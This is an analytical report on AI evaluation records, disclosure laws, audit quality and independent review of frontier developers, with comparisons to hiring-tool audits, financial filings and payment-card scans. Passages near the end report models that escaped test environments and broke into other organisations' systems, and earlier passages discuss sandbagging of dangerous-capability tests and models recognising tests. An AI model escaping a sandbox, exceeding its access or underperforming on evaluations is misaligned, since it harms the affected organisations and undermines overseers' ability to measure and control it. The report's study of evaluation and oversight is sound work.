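The first reply addresses fairness between companies but not the effect of choosing the best result. If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true level. New votes after release would gradually correct that error, but they would not show whether the developer had chosen a version that pleases voters without being better at other work.

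A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, and it can get one without fabricating data by using a small token budget or a weak scaffold. The International Network's guidance describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down and approve their experiments before testing the model. An outsider with the plan can then look for missing results.

Honest researchers can also end up training towards the test. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers try to improve on a popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit its questions. Even if every score is correct, the benchmark gradually becomes worse at predicting performance elsewhere, which is Goodhart's law in its original form.

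### When a result expires

An AI evaluation result, like an NVD entry, can become outdated without anyone changing it. One cause is saturation, when the best models' scores are too close for a benchmark to separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. It calculated saturation as e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the top and fifth-ranked models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. A value near 1 means the gap is small compared with chance variation.

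The count of 29 depends partly on a choice about sample size. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions as the sample size. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best scores 90. Their method treats the benchmark as having 20 questions and gives it a saturation score of 0.95, or "very high". With all 400 questions, the score would be 0.38, or "moderate". When they used the full question counts, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated changed little.

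A saturated safety test can show that models have an ability, but not how far that ability extends beyond the test. AISI's hacking test set became saturated when two models succeeded on nearly all of its longest tasks, even with the lower token limit.

Contamination is another cause, since a model may have seen the questions or answers during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified, and each reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's identifier. The original fixes were public, so developers could easily have included them in training data by accident.

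Keeping questions secret should help, but there is little evidence of how much. Akhtar and colleagues saw no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private, too few to draw a conclusion. Secrecy also addresses contamination more directly than saturation, since a model can score near the maximum on a test without having seen the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text.

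Finally, the system itself can change after the test. A developer may retrain the model, connect it to new tools or relax its safeguards. The company that runs the model may also compress it to save money, which can alter its answers even if its name stays the same. Each change should void some results and leave others standing:

| Change | Results it should void | Results that can stand |
|---|---|---|
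| New training or altered model weights | All results, as direct evidence about the new version | Results for the old version |
| Better tools or scaffold, or a larger token budget | Findings that the model could not do something | Tasks it has already completed |
| Weaker or different safeguards | Findings about refusals and misuse | Ability tests run with safeguards switched off |
| A new provider or a compressed model | Comparisons with earlier scores, until a short rerun agrees | Results for the earlier service |
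| An error in the answer key | The affected scores, until someone regrades the saved answers | Scores on unaffected questions |
| Test answers leak | Scores of models trained after the leak | Scores of models trained before it |

Changing the scaffold used for testing can also make later scores incomparable with earlier ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and warns that the organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A jump in scores around that date might come from the upgrade rather than from better models.

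If the record precisely identifies the model, provider, tools and safeguards, software can compare it with the system now in use and flag many of these changes. But a small correction to a model's instructions may not justify repeating months of tests, so someone still has to judge how much a change matters.

### What fields can capture

A schema can fully record some of these conditions. For others, it can store useful evidence, but the reader will still need an argument from the evaluators.

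| Condition | Can fields capture it? | What the record can contain | What still needs an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | Yes | Numbers of tasks, attempts and successes | How far the attempts were independent |
| Elicitation | Partly | Scaffold version, tools, and scores at several token budgets | Whether a determined user could do better |
| Construct validity | No, only a link to the argument | The claim and a link to the case for it | Why success on these tasks supports the claim |
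| Errors in grading | Partly | Version of the answer key, share of grades that people checked, treatment of cheating | How many errors probably remain |
| Test recognition | Partly | How often the model mentioned being tested | Whether recognition changed its behaviour |
| Selective reporting | Partly | A dated test plan and a list of all runs | Why anyone should believe the list is complete |
| Saturation and contamination | Partly | Leading scores, results of leak checks, and training dates | Whether the test still measures the ability |
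| Later changes to the system | Yes, if the identifiers are precise | Versions of the model, tools and safeguards | Whether a change is large enough to require a new test |

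## How companies have responded to AI disclosure requirements

A schema can have a field for every condition of a test, but this only helps if companies fill in the fields honestly. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from a New York City law on hiring software. Laws covering frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are too new to have produced much evidence.

### The ratio that New York employers must publish

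New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or sorts job applicants and substantially assists or replaces a person's decision. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and race, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023 and can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

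The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

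US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to post bias audits and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The searches and a follow-up survey of employers found audits from 18 of 391 employers, and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

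The researchers could not say that any employer without a posted audit had broken the law. Such an employer might not use the kind of tool the law regulates, might still be looking for an auditor, might have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or might have decided that the law did not apply. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can't see how an employer uses a tool, and the law could apply to one employer but not to another with the same product. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

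Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. A ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fines. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had already taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began. In the audits that remained, all but nine of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that it occurred.

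At least one employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs because of the law. This may have protected some applicants from a biased tool, but it may also have left them with human reviewers whose bias nobody measures.

### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This count is less strict than the earlier one because a single low ratio is enough, but it shows that some employers published unflattering results.

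The ratios were often uncertain because in 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example above also assessed 25 people of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 125 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Where audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share was 28 per cent.

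The law allows audits to use test data instead of data from real applicants when an employer has too little historical data, and 16 per cent of the audit reports did so. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will usually show little difference between large groups, however the tool treats real people, but an audit based on them can still contain every number the law requires.

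Comparing how often each group scores above the median can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If an employer interviews only the top 5 per cent of applicants, two groups may be equally likely to score above the median while almost nobody from one of them gets an interview.

A machine-readable format would have helped with some of these problems. The audits came as PDFs, slides and web pages, and six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and processing them. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. More than half of the audits had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. A simple validator would have caught this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard machine-readable format, a central repository and a rule against overwriting old audits.

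These changes would not reveal an employer that wrongly decides its tool is exempt, or settle what makes a good audit. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The state comptroller's review

The city did little to check the audits that employers posted. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

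New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but 75 per cent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants would also rarely know enough to complain, because the employer decides whether the law applies.

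The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate those the comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which carries out bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same main figures.

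Because the audits were published, the comptroller's staff could reread the same ones the city had reviewed and disagree with its conclusions. But nobody has shown that Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes this impossible to establish. They cannot tell which employers use the tools, so they have no baseline for measuring change.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

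Social expectations can also lead developers to publish records. Hugging Face encourages developers to add a model card, a page that describes how they trained a model, what it is for and where it fails. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, before the current laws on frontier models. Only 32,111 (43 per cent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

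| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Limitations | 17.4 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Evaluation | 15.4 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Citation | 14.4 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 per cent | 9 per cent |

Developers mostly described how they built the model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Software identified the sections by keyword, so a filled section could still be useless. About 85 per cent of the environmental sections came from tools that write part of the card automatically. These tools are good for recording facts that software can measure, but they cannot identify a model's limitations as easily.

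Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. The researchers compared the change in these models' downloads, between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose 2.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose 29 per cent, while the comparison group showed no significant change.

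The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second batch and should have affected the comparison group too. The evidence that fuller cards increase use is therefore suggestive at best. Even a clear rise in downloads would not show that people chose safer models or used them more carefully.

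These figures are now out of date. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study of 100 cards, found evaluation metrics in more than 90 per cent of them but information on interpretability (how the model reaches its answers) in only about 20 per cent. The studies' samples and methods differ too much to measure progress, but developers still seem more willing to supply technical details than safety information.

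### When researchers score companies on disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company adequately discloses that type of information. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and discussed the results with them. The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is good evidence that a direct request and a public score can get companies to disclose more.

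The improvement did not last. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports an average score of 40 for 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall reflects a harder test. The researchers added companies and replaced many indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that they raised the standard for several others. But some companies also became less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used in training, but it did not in 2025, even though its overall score was far higher than in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, while Meta fell from 60 to 31. A stricter test alone is unlikely to explain such large differences.

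Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose evaluation results but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. An index with no penalty attached may only get companies to do enough to avoid embarrassment.

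Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The Code was only months old, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it.

### What the laws on frontier models require

Developers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws aimed at the largest developers.

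| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Published in July 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main documents | A model documentation form and, for the most capable models, a safety framework and a risk report on each model | A public safety framework and a public report with each new model | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
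| Machine-readable format required | No | No | No |

The EU's documentation form comes closest to a machine-readable record because it has fixed headings, but companies fill it in as an ordinary document. In the risk report, developers must give more of their reasoning by explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples won't reveal a rare fault, but they might have exposed the blank answers behind Pythia's score of zero. The full report goes to the EU's AI Office, so outsiders may see only a summary.

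California gives companies more freedom. A large developer must write and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. In its report on each new model, it must summarise the risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The history of iPost and the NVD supports this, since their fixed scales and fields needed constant revision. However, two companies can both comply and still produce documents that are hard to compare.

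*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. The law gives companies a reason to keep them vague, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a specific promise than a general one.

In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. It replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Publishing the framework was useful because it let an outsider raise the question, but the argument that followed was much more about what OpenAI had promised than about whether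 the model was safe.

A later incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, exposed a gap in what companies must report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called a mistake. The law defines most reportable incidents by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, so a company could file every required report without disclosing a serious break-in that hurt nobody.

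Companies helped narrow SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the law after the technology industry lobbied them. The hack did more to change OpenAI's position than a year of paperwork did. The company had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

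### Deadlines under the White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

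The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. Federal agencies faced a similar problem in 2007, when they had to submit plans for applying Windows settings they had not yet seen. An early start may still save time if the auditors use January to learn how each company works. If the auditors begin by designing their own checks, the audits may be as hard to compare as those in New York.

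### Financial filings written for machines

Machine-readable disclosure has a longer history in financial reporting. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began phasing in a rule requiring companies to label the figures in their financial statements in XBRL, a machine-readable format. This lets software extract the same item, such as net income, from thousands of filings. Investors also use software to judge the tone of the surrounding text, which companies can word as they like.

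*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used automated downloads of company filings to estimate how many of a company's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers produced filings that software could process more easily. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative words for measuring tone in company reports. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on the words in that list, relative to those in the general Harvard list that analysts had often used before.

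Companies whose business was improving would probably have used fewer negative words from both lists. Instead, companies shifted away from the new list after its publication, and the shift was mainly among those with many machine readers, which suggests that they were writing for the software. The reworded sentences may all have been true, but the count of negative words became a poorer guide to what managers thought, consistent with Goodhart's law. A regulator that used a language model to grade AI safety frameworks could expect companies to learn which phrases earned higher grades.

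The evidence on whether XBRL helped investors is mixed. Kim, Lim and No (2012) found that share prices became less volatile around filings after the first companies adopted it. Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014) found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened and that small trades declined, perhaps because investors with better software gained an advantage. These studies cover the early years, when many investors had not yet learned to use the data. Blankespoor (2019) found that companies disclosed more figures in their footnotes once they had to label them in detail. Structured filing can therefore lead companies to disclose more, as well as to polish what they say.

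The main advantage for regulators is that software can look for patterns across many companies. US companies usually report earnings per share in whole cents, so 12.4 cents becomes 12 and 12.5 becomes 13. Malenko and Grundfest found suspiciously few unrounded results with a 4 after the decimal point, which suggests that some companies had nudged their earnings up enough to round to the next cent. In September 2020 the SEC announced the first cases from a programme that used data analysis to look for manipulated earnings per share. The flooring company Interface agreed to pay $5 million and the bank Fulton Financial $1.5 million.

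In these cases, an outside body used comparable records to find specific problems and impose penalties, which none of the AI disclosure schemes has yet clearly led to. The cases do not show that XBRL was essential, because investigators could have taken earnings per share from commercial databases. The SEC also had advantages that readers of AI evaluation records usually lack. Earnings per share has a common legal definition, and the SEC could demand the companies' internal accounts when a figure looked wrong.

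## Who checks that a record is true

Someone who wants to know whether an AI evaluation record is true has to ask four questions, each of which needs a different check.

| Question | How to check | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record fit its format? | Software compares it with the schema | Whether the contents are true |
| Is the record unaltered? | Software verifies a digital signature | Whether it was right when someone signed it |
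| Is the test accurate? | Someone tries it on a system whose flaws they already know | Whether it would find other flaws |
| Does the conclusion follow? | An expert goes through the evidence and the reasoning | Whether there is evidence the expert did not see |

### Laboratories that tested the scanners

A validator like the one in Every Eval Ever checks individual records. For SCAP, NIST also had laboratories test the products that write the records, because one faulty scanner can produce thousands of faulty results.

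NIST dates its SCAP Validation Program to 2009. According to NIST's *Termination of Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) Testing accreditation* (2025), however, SCAP testing had joined its laboratory accreditation scheme in December 2007, shortly before federal agencies had to check their Windows settings with a validated tool. Vendors did not test their own products for validation. Independent laboratories accredited by NIST tested them against the SCAP standards and submitted the reports.

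The laboratories tested conformance, but they could not tell whether a customer would configure the product properly or whether its checklist covered the right risks. A validated scanner set up as badly as Equifax's could still have missed the flaw on the dispute website.

In June 2025 NIST stopped accrediting laboratories for this work, and it accepted the last test reports on 2 September. It cited the field's growth and changing needs but gave little other explanation. SCAP 1.4 came out nine months later, so no product has gone through the programme for the current version. Buyers will have to rely more on vendors' own declarations, which cost less than laboratory tests, but a buyer who doubts a declaration will have to test the product.

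### Proving which test ran

Digital signatures can show whether anyone has changed a record. The tester's software reduces the file to a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does, and signs the hash with a secret key. Readers can check the signature with a matching public key. SCAP has a specification for such signatures. A signature does not prevent a tester from signing a false result, or a developer from submitting one model for testing and selling another.

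Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated and encrypted area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The secure environment starts from a published software image and creates new encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software and the public key.
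3. The developer and the auditor compare the attestation with the published image and check the signature against the hardware maker's key.
4. The developer encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the secure environment can read them. The developer cannot train on the questions, and the auditor cannot copy the model.
5. The environment runs the test and produces one overall result.
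6. It publishes a second attestation in a public log, linking hashes of the model, the program and the questions to that result.
7. When somebody later uses the model in a secure environment, the software checks that its hash matches the tested one. The user gets a receipt that links the prompt and the answer to the test result.

The last step would help with one way AI results go out of date, because a user could tell if a company had replaced or compressed the model since the test.

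Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's secure hardware and tested a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The hardware had no graphics processors and little memory, so they compressed the model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The prototype handled 1.84 tokens a second. At that rate, a single hacking task with the 50-million-token limit that AISI used would take more than ten months. The researchers expect secure graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to about five times. Purely mathematical proofs that a model produced a result would not need secure hardware, but they are far slower still.

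Readers also have to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such systems. If the test ran on hardware from several makers, readers could choose which maker's attestation to believe, but a breach of any one system could leak the model and the test questions.

An attestation can prove which test ran, but not that the test was good. The prototype scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, or 57.4 per cent excluding the answers that the software could not interpret. The secure environment could have issued a valid attestation for either figure. It could also have issued one for Pythia's false score of zero. An outsider would not have seen the individual answers that exposed that mistake, because the environment releases only the overall result.

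### A web shop with 35 planted flaws

In the payment-card industry, many people rely on a test that few have checked. Shops that take card payments online have to pass a security scan every quarter and report the result to their bank. Only those with more than about a million transactions a year may also need an on-site audit. Most small shops rely on the scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

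Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a working online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and industry rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could be certified. The six flaws that no outside scan can detect involved stored data, such as saved card security codes. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the industry's approved list. After each scan, they repaired only what the company required and ordered another scan until the shop passed.

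All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The study does not name them because some of their contracts forbid customers from publishing test results.

| Scanner | Price per year | Flaws found, out of 29 | Repairs required | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2, approved | $2,190 | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| No. 5, approved | $250 | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Nos. 1 and 4, approved, with a shared scanning system | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 10 | 18 |
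| No. 6, not approved | $236 | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| No. 3, not approved | $804 | 7 | 3 | 25 |

(One repair sometimes removed a second flaw, so the last two columns need not add up to 29.)

Some of these flaws were hard to find. No scanner detected that an attacker could send commands to the database through the login forms, although the shop's logs show that each scanner tried, sending between 24,000 and 147,000 requests. But all six noticed that the database was open to the internet, which the industry's guidelines treat as an automatic failure. Technical difficulty therefore cannot explain why four of the companies reported it as a minor matter and issued a certificate anyway.

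The strictest scanner also mistook the shop's currency menu for a security flaw, so the researchers had to change working code to get their certificate.

Rahaman and colleagues then wrote a simpler tool with 17 checks that would not disturb a live website, and ran it on 1,203 sites that accept card payments. Of these, 1,031 (86 per cent) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. Nearly three-quarters of those sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had tampered with them. Only one of the six scanners had caught this flaw on the test shop, which is consistent with how common it was on live sites. More alarming flaws were less common. For example, 14 per cent of all the sites sent sensitive information without encryption, and 5 per cent had an exposed database port.

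The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since their banks required one, but could not confirm this. Some sites may have been operating without a valid certificate, which would point to lax banks rather than weak scanners. The study also tested only six scanners, and the tests date from 2019.

### When the assessed party picks the assessor

A shop orders and pays for its own scan, and the bank accepts a certificate from any approved scanner. On the test shop, scanner no. 5 required 13 repairs, while no. 2 required 21 and charged almost nine times as much. An owner who only wants to keep taking cards has good reason to prefer no. 5, and a scanning company that fails too many shops may lose them to a more lenient competitor.

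The study did not test whether this pressure explains the waived flaws. The most expensive scanner required only ten repairs, so price was not a reliable guide to strictness. Still, the arrangement gives nobody involved in the sale much reason to want a stricter scan.

The industry's council could counter this by anonymously ordering scans for a flawed shop, as the researchers did, and striking off companies that pass it. The council already tests applicants on a practice site before approving them, but they know it is a test. AI auditors could face a similar trial, using a model trained to hide a dangerous ability. This would be worth trying before the companies in the White House accord, which also choose their own auditors, begin to publish favourable reports.

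### What METR agreed with

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it estimates how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the August 2026 report, in which the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

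METR examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

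A record might rate risk as "low" because the models cannot do much harm or because their safeguards are good. The field would be the same in both cases, but the reason determines how long the conclusion lasts. If it depends on the models' limited capabilities, a more capable model needs a new argument, whereas good safeguards might protect against that model too.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they saw the report but not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

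In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D), but found Anthropic's argument inadequate. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on an internal survey about the use of the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

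METR returned to the subject in November with much fuller access, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR's view of the risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated R&D, February 2026 | The report and some non-public material | Very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | The internal report only | Low | This depended mainly on limited abilities |
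| Automated R&D, August 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

A record that stored only whether the reviewer agreed would contain "yes" three times.

### Transcripts, reruns and staff

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic realised that the search had missed a set, which turned out to contain a fourth incident.

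This is good evidence that outside review can help, because just preparing for it exposed a gap in coverage. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. A reviewer with access to the transcripts could check a sample by hand or repeat the search with another developer's model, which would be less likely to miss the same problems as Claude.

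Transcripts only cover the tests somebody ran. A reviewer has to be able to rerun a test to find out whether a larger token budget or a better scaffold would have turned failures into successes. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 helped make up for the weak survey in this way.

Reviewers also need to talk to staff, who may know which tests broke or were left out of the report. For its first review of this kind, in 2025, METR asked follow-up questions about Anthropic's arguments and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic's report and METR's review then both went through several revisions, so the questions improved the record itself, which a verdict at the end could not have done.

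Anthropic has since gone further and begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

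### Grading how deep an audit went

Because access varies so much, "independently reviewed" tells a reader little. Accountants deal with a similar problem by distinguishing limited assurance, which rests largely on questions and plausibility checks, from reasonable assurance, which requires much more testing of the underlying records. AI auditing has no settled equivalent, but METR's work suggests what the grades might be:

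| Grade | What the reviewer does | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reads the company's full internal report | Weak arguments, and evidence missing from the public version |
| Intermediate | Also examines transcripts and raw data, and questions staff | Miscounted answers, missed incidents and unreported tests |
| High | Also reruns important tests and designs new ones | Weak elicitation, faulty graders and risks the company did not test for |

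Such a scale would make it harder to present a quick reading as a full investigation. But it would measure the auditor's effort, and even a thorough audit cannot settle a question that nobody knows how to test.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for new evidence, than like auditors checking off a company's claims. On this view, a high grade for checking a vague claim could give false comfort. The objection is weaker for narrow claims, such as how many transcripts a company searched, which an auditor can already check.

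### Cost, secrecy and independence

Deep reviews take a lot of work. A team of six cannot read 481 million transcripts, so it has to rely on samples and software, and it spends much of its time learning how the company works. A small developer may be unable to host such a team. It would make sense to reserve the highest grade for the most capable models, where a wrong conclusion could do the most harm.

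Secrecy is harder to deal with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let the reviewers publish their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This may be a sound reason for both safety and commercial purposes, but readers cannot judge that without seeing what Anthropic removed. METR also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

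METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that, except where noted, the companies had held back nothing else important to the conclusions. These statements at least let readers see where the gaps are. Cotra wants reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly to let outsiders judge the reviewers and to make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

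Some critics doubt that METR can be a real check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

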